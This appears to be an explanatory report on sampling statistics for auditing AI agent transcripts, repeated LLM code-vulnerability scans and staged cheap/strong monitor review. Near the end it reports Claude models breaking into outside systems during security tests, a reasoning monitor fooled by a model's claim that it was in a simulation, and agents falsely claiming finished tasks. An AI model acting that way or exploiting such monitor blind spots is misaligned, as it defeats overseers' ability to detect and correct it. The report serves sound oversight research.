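A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs about 60,000 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Human reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 need about 37,000, which would cost the company nearly $1.9 million at $50 each. That is almost four times the cost of checking every transcript its monitor flagged.

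Reviewers who choose the smallest sufficient sample will often find a problem in it, even when the true rate is below the rate they want to rule out. If the true rate is half that limit, the sample is clean only about 22% of the time. If it is a tenth of the limit, the sample still contains a recognised problem about one time in four.

The 95% is also not the probability that the failure rate is below p, which depends on what the reviewers believed beforehand. In an example from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), someone who thought failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44% after 520 clean results. Kaur suggests choosing the sample size according to how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as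 an unnecessary delay, would need 92,097 clean results to favour a rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 strongly enough to justify release.

A clean sample should at least come with an upper limit on the rate. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records match a description. When a sample contains no match, the system reports a limit based on 90% confidence instead of a range from zero to zero. The limit is slightly cautious because reviewers who never draw the same record twice are a little less likely to miss every match in a finite collection than if repeats were allowed.

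Without such a limit, researchers can mistake the result of a small sample for a real effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives an example from an experiment with randomly scheduled tool failures. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 groups of 50 trials contained a failure. We would expect about 88 of them to contain none by chance.

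### How a clean sample can mislead

The formula treats each transcript as independent evidence. Suppose a scanner reads 120 transcripts from 12 tasks, each run ten times, and a flawed task goes wrong on every run. If 5% of tasks are flawed, all 12 will be sound about 54% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the flaw rate is below 5%.

Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten per group and a correlation of only 0.1, 120 transcripts count as about 63 independent ones. Mohl and colleagues suggest instead that correlation may make their intervals too cautious. That could be true if reviewers read a few transcripts from every group, because those few would represent the rest. If reviewers sample only some of the groups, Kaur's adjustment is in the right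 direction.

Reviewers also have to say what they counted. Kaur cites the published safety results for Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so readers cannot tell from this figure what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

Overestimating sensitivity also weakens the result. If reviewers assume a sensitivity of 0.8 and read 74 transcripts, but their true sensitivity is 0.5, they will get a clean sample about 15% of the time when the failure rate is 5%. Mohl and colleagues call their assumption of 0.5 for scanners conservative, but five of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw type they tested fell below that, one at 0.17. With a sensitivity of 0.17 and the same 5% failure rate, a sample of 120 transcripts would come back clean 36% of the time.

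Sensitivity is hard to measure well when problems are rare. Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed bad examples, but the company's entire collection contains only 100 bad transcripts. With that many examples, the lower limit on the estimate would be about 0.78 if the true sensitivity were 0.85. A reader with high average sensitivity can also miss one kind of failure every time, and no number of clean transcripts can rule that kind out.

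The formula also assumes that someone verifies every flag. In a sample of 120 good transcripts, a scanner with a specificity of 0.99 has about a 70% chance of flagging at least one, so without verification most samples of that size would not come back clean. Over 60,000 good transcripts, it would raise about 600 false flags. The checker can also dismiss real problems by mistake. If the scanner catches half the bad transcripts and the checker recognises 80% of those, their combined sensitivity is 0.4, and the sample needed to rule out a 5% rate rises from 119 to 149.

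Changing the plan partway through raises the chance of a false pass, just as repeating an elusion test does. Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 plan to read 74 transcripts but find one problem. A fixed sample of 117 with at most one problem would also rule out a 5% rate, so they read 43 more and find nothing. If the true rate is 5%, the total chance of a false pass under this approach is about 7.5%. Reviewers who start counting again after every problem will eventually get 74 clean transcripts in a row whatever the rate, and at a rate of 5% this takes about 490 readings on average.

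A clean sample is also evidence only about the kind of material it came from. Kaur points out that a clean test sets no upper bound on failures in real use unless something links the test prompts to that use. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries represent ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

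### Sampling that can stop at any time

Reviewers can keep the freedom to change their plan by treating the sample as a series of bets, as in an e-process. Suppose the reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 start with $1 and bet that each transcript will come back clean. If the failure rate is 5%, they find a problem in 4% of readings, so fair odds multiply a winning stake by 1 / 0.96. If they stake everything each time, one problem leaves them with nothing, but 74 clean transcripts in a row turn the $1 into more than $20, the 1/α threshold for α = 0.05. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure formula.

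If they stake only half their money each time, they need 146 clean transcripts to reach $20. But if they find one problem, they can still reach $20 after 180 readings in total. The chance of wrongly ruling out the 5% rate is at most 5%, however often they check. Staking half takes about twice as much reading when nothing is wrong.

A developer who repairs every known failure may care more about failures that nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. After each session, they bet that new kinds have become rare, dividing the money among bets that start at many different points in testing. New kinds appear often at first, so someone who bet everything from the beginning would lose most of the money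 early in testing.

Li and colleagues tested the method by drawing repeatedly from 4,961 real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds with the help of a language model. With correct labels, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. Under the zero-failure formula, 29 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a 10% rate, but here about a fifth of the sessions were possible failures, and testers had to see many different kinds before new ones became uncommon.

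Li and colleagues also tested ways to replace some verified labels with cheap automated ones. Every real failure must still have some chance of being verified, since otherwise the automated labeller could miss the same kind of failure indefinitely. One version needed only 896 verified labels instead of 3,045, but took 8,943 sessions. If a verified label cost $50, as the company's checks do, this would save about $107,000 on verification. The method would save money overall if each additional session cost less than about $18 to run and label automatically.

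### Steering the sample towards likely failures

Most of the tasks in a random sample are ones the system handles well. If a system is weak on one kind of task that makes up 5% of its work, a random sample of 20 contains about one such task. An auditor who suspects the weakness could use all 20 tests on that kind of task, but the results would no longer show how well the system performs on average.

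*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests two competing hypotheses about failure modes, which it defines as sufficiently large groups of inputs on which a system's average score falls below a threshold. In the paper's experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of inputs. The "model's null" is that the system has no failure mode. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will settle on one within a budget of m tests. Evidence against the model's null exposes a failure mode, while evidence against the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

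Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that the model scores 65% on a chosen group. As in Wald's test, the auditor keeps a likelihood ratio, multiplying it by about 2.3 (0.35 / 0.15) for each wrong answer and by about 0.76 (0.65 / 0.85) for each right one. When the ratio reaches 20, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that the model meets the threshold on that group. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to reject it, and if the true accuracy is 65%, rejection takes roughly 25 answers.

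The auditor can use earlier results to choose the next group and stop at any time. If every group really scores at least 85%, none of these bets can make money on average, so switching between groups doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

The test of the auditor's null begins at the mth observation and bets that the groups now under test score above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of a valid test rejecting this hypothesis earlier is at most the permitted error probability, because the auditor might still find the failure mode at the end of the budget. The audit stops when either test reaches 20. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so running both tests does not require a threshold above 20.

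In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak spot could expose it in 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who had to learn where to look did much better than two strategies fixed in advance, one of which sampled evenly across subjects and education levels. The most successful test updated its estimate of the group's accuracy after each answer and spread its stakes over possible starting points, to allow for early answers spent learning where to look.

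The second experiment used a language model that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories. The same test again found failures most often and with the fewest observations, except when compared with an auditor who knew some weak categories beforehand.

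Zhou and colleagues report that audits sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, but they don't give an overall percentage of samples saved. The two fixed strategies often passed systems that had a real failure mode, so a pass is weak evidence of safety if the auditor is poor at finding failures.

Steering helps much more with exposing rare failures than with ruling them out. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 and an auditor suspects that one group fails 1% of the time. One failure multiplies the evidence by 100, so a single failure within the first 162 transcripts is enough to reject the hypothesis that the model is within the limit. If the auditor is right, there is about an 80% chance of seeing a failure by then. But a perfect reader still needs about 30,000 clean transcripts to conclude that the tested groups fail less often than 1 in 10,000.

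Li and colleagues show how testers can oversample some kinds of task and still put an upper limit on the overall probability of a new failure, provided they know how much they oversampled each kind. Suppose transcripts in which an agent moves money make up 1% of use but half the sample. A new failure in that half counts as 0.02 of a failure, and one in the other half counts as 1.98. These weights restrict testers to bets about half as large as with random sampling, so they need roughly twice as many clean transcripts.

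### When sampling cannot replace full coverage

Mohl and colleagues consider very low flaw rates acceptable in a benchmark, but each bad transcript the company misses costs it $1,000,000. A clean scan of 60,000 transcripts would support a claim that its collection contains fewer than about 100 bad ones, but 99 would still mean losses of $99 million. The scan would also do little to prevent those losses, because any particular bad transcript has a 6% chance of being in the sample and a 50% chance of being recognised if it is, or a 3% chance of being caught.

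If even one bad transcript is intolerable, a perfect scanner has to read 950,000 of the million to have a 95% chance of finding it. A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss it half the time even if it read the whole collection. The company therefore needs both full coverage and a sensitive scanner.

Developers who test a model before release face a harder version of this problem, because they cannot read every future conversation. Kaur calculates that for any harm rate p below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result on at most 100,000 independent tests cannot halve the odds that the true rate is p rather than p/2. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

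A more discriminating test can also help. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give as much evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate the 90% by attacking a model they know to be dangerous. However, they must count a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt depends on the previous one.

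Sampling is also unsuitable when the monitor has to act on individual items. A monitor meant to stop agents from sending out customer records has to read every transcript as it unfolds, since an agent whose transcript wasn't sampled could send the records before anyone looked.

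## When to stop scanning the same code again

A conventional static analyser applies fixed rules to source code, so a second scan of unchanged code gives the same results. But a language model picks each token partly at random, so two scans with the same prompt can follow different lines of reasoning. On one scan a model may trace a value through three functions and find a flaw, and on the next it may stop at the second function. Another scan can therefore find something new, but a company has to pay for it and for people to check what it reports.

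### Ten scans of Pillow

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, measured this variation on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python. Their scanner, BugStone-E2E, uses rules derived from publicly known vulnerabilities. Ordinary software finds the places that match a rule and discards those that look harmless. A language model then judges whether each remaining place contains the flaw. The model, GPT-5 mini, judged the same 8,115 places in all ten scans, so only its judgments could differ.

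Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 locations as flawed. Together they reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. An average scan found 55% of the 243. The table shows how the total grew with each added scan, averaged over the possible orders of the scans. The costs assume the average model fee of $161 per scan.

| Scan | New locations | Total so far | Share of the 243 | Model cost per new location |
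|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 134 | 134 | 55.3% | $1.20 |
| Second | 32 | 166 | 68% | $5 |
| Third | 18 | 184 | 75.8% | $9 |
| Fourth and fifth | 12 each | 208 | 85.7% | $13 |
| Sixth to tenth | 7 each | 243 | 100% | $23 |

The model switched between "flawed" and "not flawed" on only 509 of the 8,115 places. The scanner gave the model small batches of places from the same file, and all 509 were in 153 of the 1,345 batches. When the model changed its judgment on one place, it tended to change it on others in the same batch.

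A finding here is only a model's judgment that a location in the code is flawed. Wu and colleagues did not run Pillow to confirm any of the 243 findings, so nobody knows how many are real vulnerabilities.

### Whether the extra findings are real

Perhaps real flaws turn up on every scan and the findings that come and go are mostly mistakes. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to fit this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times with each of five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, then compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a conventional analyser. Of the 158 findings that matched one from Snyk Code, 134 appeared in all of a configuration's five scans. Of the 161 unmatched findings, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five.

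Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, and their reference findings came from Snyk Code, a product the company sells. An unmatched finding may therefore be a real flaw that Snyk Code missed. In one project, all 25 Claude scans reported an unsafe database query that was not in the reference set, and Tal and colleagues think the report was probably right. But a finding can recur on every scan and still be wrong. In another project, all 25 scans reported the same kind of flaw in code that never contacts a database.

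The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. A finding matched the reference set if it had the right flaw type, but two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they had the same flaw type, file and line. If a model placed one unmatched flaw on line 40 in one scan and line 41 in another, the flaw would count as two findings that each appeared once.

One scan can also find flaws that survive review but that another scan misses. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, scanned a production codebase twice with each of 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They counted security flaws only after a review that included an independent reading of the source code. On average, a single scan found between 68% and 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same combination found over two scans.

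The Pillow test offers a little more evidence. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version that Wu and colleagues scanned, and five of them were in places the model judged. A typical scan reported one of the five, while the ten scans together reported four. If checking a finding costs $200, the first scan and its checks would cost about $27,000 and find one known vulnerability. The next nine scans and their checks would cost about $23,000 in total and find three more, at under $8,000 per vulnerability. Four vulnerabilities are too few to support a general claim, and some of the other findings may also be real, but these results give no reason to dismiss findings from later scans.

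### Estimating what the next scan will add

A monitor can use the results of past scans to estimate how much another would add. The method comes from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which software runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find flaws. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in a survey, and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

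Suppose 1,000 tests triggered 40 kinds of behaviour, and six of those kinds occurred in only one test each. Any of the 1,000 tests could have come last. The last test would have shown something new only if it was one of the six tests with a unique result, which has a probability of 6 in 1,000. The next test has about the same chance of showing something new. This is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

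A tester can use this to estimate residual risk even before finding any vulnerability. An input that exposed a vulnerability would also show a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour, 0.6% in the example, is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes a vulnerability. Counting only vulnerabilities would give an estimate of zero, because the tester hasn't found any. Since a fuzzer may run millions more tests, a client might want a much lower limit. Böhme gives the example of a client who requires one in 100 million.

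A code scan can report several new findings at once, so the same ratio gives an expected number instead of a probability. In the Pillow test, 55 locations appeared in only one of ten scans, so an eleventh scan should add about 5.5 new locations. The actual number should be slightly lower, because 5.5 is exactly what the tenth scan added on average across the possible orders of the ten scans.

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, including those they have not seen. Wu and colleagues used a method called Chao2, which compares the number of findings seen once (Q1) with the number seen twice (Q2) over t scans:

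findings not yet seen ≈ (t − 1) / t × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

If many findings have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the scanner is still reporting rare findings for the first time, and many more probably remain. For Pillow, the estimated total is about 302 locations, which implies that roughly 23 appeared in exactly two scans. The ten scans had found about 80% of the estimated total. At 5.5 new locations per scan and falling, finding the other 59 would take more than ten further scans. The 302 is an estimate of how many locations this scanner might report as flawed, not of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

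### A rule for stopping

The company should scan again only if the expected value of the new confirmed findings exceeds the cost of the scan and of checking what it reports. This applies the earlier comparison between the value and cost of information to a whole scan. If N is the expected number of new findings, q the share that checking will confirm, and V the value of a confirmed finding, the company should continue as long as

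N × q × V > cost of a scan + N × cost of a check

Suppose five scans of a program produced 20 distinct findings, five of which appeared in only one scan. N, the expected number of new findings in the next scan, is 5 / 5, or 1. A scan costs $150, checking a new finding costs $200, a third of new findings turn out to be real, and each real one is worth $2,000 to the company. The next scan has an expected benefit of about $667 and an expected cost of $350, so the company continues. After ten scans, only two findings have appeared in just one scan, so N is 2 / 10, or 0.2. Another scan now has an expected benefit of about $133 and an expected cost of $190, so the company stops.

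As with a well-ranked pool of documents, it is enough to consider only the next scan when deciding whether to stop, because each scan is expected to add less than the one before. The exception is when later findings are more likely to be real or more valuable than earlier ones.

In the Pillow test, an eleventh scan would cost about $29 in model fees per new location. Checking each location would probably cost more. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an illustrative range of $50 to $500 per report, based on half an hour to two hours of work at $100 to $250 an hour. If each check cost $200 and 30% of the new locations were real vulnerabilities, the eleventh scan would be worthwhile if a confirmed vulnerability was worth more than about $760. If only 5% were real, the threshold would be about $4,600.

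The 30% comes from Wu and colleagues' scans of 14 other projects. They tested 2,125 findings by trying to trigger each flaw in the running program, and got evidence such as a crash for 644. They rejected 1,099 and could not settle the remaining 382. The confirmed share may be lower among findings that appear in only one scan. Before paying for another scan, a company can estimate that share by checking a random sample of those findings.

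The average cost of past findings is a poor guide to whether to scan the same code again, because a company needs to know how many new findings the next run will add. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that 1,000 runs of an Anthropic model on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program for processing media files, cost about $10,000. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that the average OpenBSD finding cost at most $417 to $833 before checking, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48.

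Each new flaw can cost much more to find on the second scan than on the first. With the most productive combination that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, built on the model GLM-5.3, one scan cost about $105 in model fees and found 121 confirmed flaws on average, or $0.87 per flaw. A second scan raised the total to 160, so each additional flaw cost about $2.70.

### The cost of checking

Anthropic says finding flaws has become much easier in its work with Mythos Preview, so the bottleneck is now people's capacity to assess, report and fix them. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities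 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

The outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the findings they reviewed, but a company should be wary of using that figure for q. Echo, the software supply-chain company that compiled the numbers, warns that the reviewed findings were probably not a random selection. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines the true positive rate to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, which may be worth nothing to a company looking for new flaws to repair.

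The value of q also depends on what the company counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 of the earlier model's reports they sent to Firefox's makers described real bugs. Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 as accepted vulnerabilities. For reports like these, a company that wants to fix every bug could set q near 100%, but one that cares only about security should set it near 20%.

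Another scan is less attractive when earlier findings are waiting to be tested. Of the 2,933 findings in Wu and colleagues' 14 projects, 808 were untested, including 704 in the operating system FreeBSD. A new finding in FreeBSD is useful only if it deserves testing before some of those 704. If testing an old finding would bring an average net benefit of $400, and testing a new one means leaving an old one untested, the company should add $400 to the cost of testing each new finding.

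Further scans are easier to justify when findings take less effort to check. AddressSanitizer, for example, can automatically confirm a memory error by detecting it as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues encountered no false positives among their FFmpeg findings when they used it. Many other kinds of flaws do not produce such a clear signal.

A company can also have the model recheck its own findings before people see them, but the recheck will discard some real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws across all the combinations and discarded another 455 that a later review judged to be real, or about 10% of the real flaws they had found. These totals count a flaw once for each combination that found it.

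### What repeated scans cannot find

Repeating a scan will not reveal flaws that the scanner cannot report. Of the 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed in Pillow, 16 never reached the language model. Fourteen did not match any rule at the right place in the code, eight of them because the scanner had no rule for that type of flaw. The filter that removes harmless-looking places discarded the other two. The Good-Turing estimate would still fall towards zero as the scans continued, because it covers only flaws that the scanner can report.

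The same thing can happen when a model reads all the code. On the largest project in Snyk's test, one Claude configuration got the same score on all five scans, but each scan missed every reference finding in which a user could reach files outside the intended folder. A company that judged the scanner by its consistency would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing anything.

A second scanner can find some vulnerabilities that the first misses. Wu and colleagues tested several scanners on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that its developers had disclosed later. BugStone-E2E found 33 with GPT-5 mini, and running it with Kimi-K2.5 added only two. Three other scanners added eight more, bringing the total to 43. No scanner found the remaining 21. The test covered a single program, and the other scanners also used different models, so it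 does not show which scanner is best in general. But it suggests that once a scanner finds little new, the company may find more with a different one.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that extensive fuzzing and human review had missed.

The evidence is less clear on whether changing only the model helps. In the Pillow test, ten scans with GPT-5 mini found 97% to 99% of what each of three other OpenAI models reported in a single scan. A scan with one of those models, GPT-5.5, cost about $900, enough for five scans with GPT-5 mini. But in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the best of the 24 combinations found only 160 of the 265 confirmed flaws they found in total, and 38 flaws were each found by only one combination.

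Part of that gap is due to the number of scans, since the 265 came from 48 scans and the 160 from two. The scanners' designs may explain some of the rest. BugStone-E2E gives every model the same list of places to judge, while Galea Curmi and Wilde's scanner lets the model investigate whole files, which leaves more room for models to notice different things.

### Doubts about the estimates

Duplicate reports can keep a company scanning for too long. If two scans describe the same flaw differently and nobody merges the reports, the flaw is counted as two flaws, each seen once. Suppose 20 of the 55 Pillow locations seen once were really ten flaws that two scans had placed on different lines. The expected number of new findings from the next scan would then be 3.5 instead of 5.5. Merging reports of different flaws can make the company stop too early.

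The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the next scan will be like the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file and started with the files most likely to contain flaws. Most findings would appear only once because only one agent had looked closely at each file, and the next run would go to a less promising file. A company that divides the work like this should count a complete pass over the code as one scan. The estimate also fails if the company tells the model not to report again what earlier scans found, because nothing can appear twice.

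Clusters of related findings are a milder problem, because they make results vary more from scan to scan without biasing the expected number. Each of the ten Pillow scans reported between one and ten locations that no other scan did. A company that stopped after the first scan with only one new finding could therefore be stopping because of chance.

Fuzzers also break the assumption, because they generate new inputs based on how earlier ones performed. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs and found that they still became more accurate as testing continued. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, are more doubtful about estimates of the total. They point out that these estimates assume independent inputs, and that researchers have been unable to check them properly because nobody knows the true total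 for a large real program.

Liyanage and colleagues propose two tests. The first uses artificial programs whose true total is known. The second groups the same fuzzing data into longer periods, such as 60 minutes instead of 15, which should hardly change a reliable estimate. A company could try something similar by treating ten scans as five pairs and recalculating the total. These doubts matter more for the estimate of 302 locations in Pillow than for the expected 5.5 new ones, because estimating the total means inferring how many findings have never appeared, while predicting the new ones only assumes that the next scan will be like the others.

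Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a useful total to estimate. Spring argues from the theory of computing that no general method can list every vulnerability in a program, and that the supply is effectively unlimited. If so, a company can never conclude that it has found most of the flaws in its code. It can still decide that another scan is not worth running, because the stopping rule uses only the rate of new findings. Spring recommends putting more money into distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand undiscovered flaws.

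## Dividing the work between cheap monitors, strong monitors and people

Monitors and human reviewers differ greatly in price and skill, so a company with a million transcripts can divide the work among them. In a staged review, a cheap monitor reads every transcript, a strong monitor reads the ones the cheap monitor passes on, and people read the ones the strong monitor flags.

Each stage has its own stopping point because mistakes have different consequences at each. Nobody looks again at a bad transcript that the cheap monitor clears, whereas the company pays for only one more automated reading if that monitor flags a good one. The cheap monitor should send anything even slightly suspicious to the strong monitor. The strong monitor needs a higher threshold because each of its false flags takes up a person's time.

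### What each stage costs and finds

Suppose the cheap monitor costs $0.001 per transcript and the strong one $0.20. A person's check costs $30, less than the $50 assumed earlier, because the strong monitor marks the suspicious passage. The cheap monitor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and sends 50,000 transcripts to the strong monitor. The strong monitor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, as in the earlier examples.

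| Reader | Transcripts read | Bad ones among them | Sent to the next stage | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50,000 | $1,000 |
| Strong monitor | 50,000 | 95 | 585 | $10,000 |
| People | 585 | 85.5 | – | $17,500 |

The review costs about $28,500 and finds 85 or 86 of the 100 bad transcripts, provided that people recognise every bad one they read.

If the strong monitor read everything instead, it would cost $200,000 to run and send people 10,089 flags, which would cost another $303,000 to check. The company would find 90 bad transcripts for about $503,000, and the four or five extra catches would cost about $105,000 each. About 60% of the extra money would pay people to check false flags, so the cheap monitor saves more on human review than on running the strong monitor.

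The staged review is the better choice if a miss costs less than $105,000. At the company's earlier figure of $1,000,000 per miss, using either the staged review or the strong monitor alone saves less on review than it loses through extra misses, so people should check every transcript that either monitor flags. The table adds the cost of the misses to the cost of the review.

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Bad transcripts found | Total if a miss costs $10,000 | Total if a miss costs $1,000,000 |
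|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People check what both monitors flag | $28,500 | 85.5 | $174,000 | $14.5 million |
| Strong monitor reads everything | $503,000 | 90 | $603,000 | $10.5 million |
| People check what either monitor flags | $1,976,000 | 99.5 | $1,981,000 | $2.5 million |

Of these three arrangements, having the strong monitor read everything is cheapest only if a miss costs between about $105,000 and $155,000.

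The company can also move the cheap monitor's threshold. Sending one more good transcript to the strong monitor costs about $0.50 on average: $0.20 for the monitor plus a 1% chance of a $30 check. If a miss costs $20,000, then under the cost-ratio rule the company should send on any transcript with more than about a 1 in 36,000 chance of being bad. The transcripts that the cheap monitor clears have an average risk of 1 in 190,000, so most should stay cleared, but some close to the threshold may be worth sending to the strong monitor.

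The strong monitor in this example costs 200 times as much as the cheap one. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), prices per token differ only about tenfold between tiers of model. The rest of the gap must come from how much each monitor reads and writes. For a transcript of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every new message reads 5,050 messages, counting repeats, compared with 100 for a monitor that reads each message once.

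A more expensive model isn't always a much better judge. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared models with human labels on 900 judgments about whether an agent's transcript showed a given type of failure. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels 94.9% of the time for $0.31, and GPT-5.4 matched them 96.4% of the time for $4.89. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.2 points of GPT-5.4 for $0.17. If most types of failure were rare, though, the models could have reached this accuracy while missing many of the failures.

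The cheapest first stage uses no model. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settle 74.2% of an agent's steps, and a model costing $0.0003 per step judges the uncertain ones. This cuts the model's fees by about three quarters, though that figure ignores any bad steps the rules wrongly clear. The company could let its cheap monitor clear transcripts in the same way, but not make the final decision to flag them, because only 95 of the 50,000 transcripts it passes on are bad.

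### When the monitors make the same mistakes

The figure of 85 or 86 assumes that the strong monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts it receives. But the two monitors may miss some of the same transcripts. If the strong monitor would miss ten of the 100 bad transcripts, and those ten include all five that the cheap monitor misses, the staged review finds 90. Having the strong monitor read everything would also find 90, so spending the extra $474,000 wouldn't find any more. If the monitors never miss the same transcript, the staged review finds 85.

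Shared misses do more damage when people check every transcript that either monitor flags. The company would find 95 bad transcripts instead of 99 or 100, because the strong monitor would add nothing to what the cheap one found. Shared misses also make errors harder to discover. If the company used the strong monitor to audit transcripts that the cheap one had cleared, it would find none of the five bad ones, so people have to read some of the cleared transcripts themselves.

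People may also miss the same things the monitors miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command while approving a coding agent's actions. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and an automated classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, people blocked only six, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A person reviewing the commands this classifier allowed would therefore have stopped very few more. But the testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

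False alarms can also overlap, because a cheap monitor passes on the good transcripts that look most suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both stages of the auto mode classifier. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
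| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage still blocked about 5% of the harmless actions it received. If the company's strong monitor did the same, people would receive about 2,400 transcripts instead of 585, and the review would cost $84,000, still only a sixth of the cost of having the strong monitor read everything. The second stage let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first had caught, close to the 10% assumed for the company. The overall miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

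Stages that see different evidence should be less likely to miss the same incident. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, and reports that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have missed one. In that incident, the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A second monitor reading the same reasoning could make the same mistake. The auto mode classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's justifications can't mislead it. It would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on.

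A later stage can't catch an incident in a transcript that the first stage never reads. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found all four incidents again and no others as serious. At the company's price of $0.20 per transcript, Claude's review would have cost about $1.8 million, compared with $96 million for having Claude read every transcript.

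### A simple detector against a large model

Sometimes the cheap monitor is also the better one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani trained a small detector on the words and word pairs in customer-service transcripts and compared it with language models acting as judges. The best of these judges was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read each transcript without the agent's final message.

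The table shows the results when each method flags 10% of transcripts. The number found per hour is based on a person taking five minutes to check each flag. The last column is an estimate of how the judge would have done on the detector's test set.

| | Detector | Judge, as reported | Judge, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time per transcript | 1.19 ms | about 4,000 ms | about 4,000 ms |
| False successes in the test set | 7% | 45% | 7% |
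| Share of false successes caught | 72% | 13% | about 16% |
| Precision | 50% | 58% | about 11% |
| False successes found per hour of checking | 6 | 7 | 1.3 |

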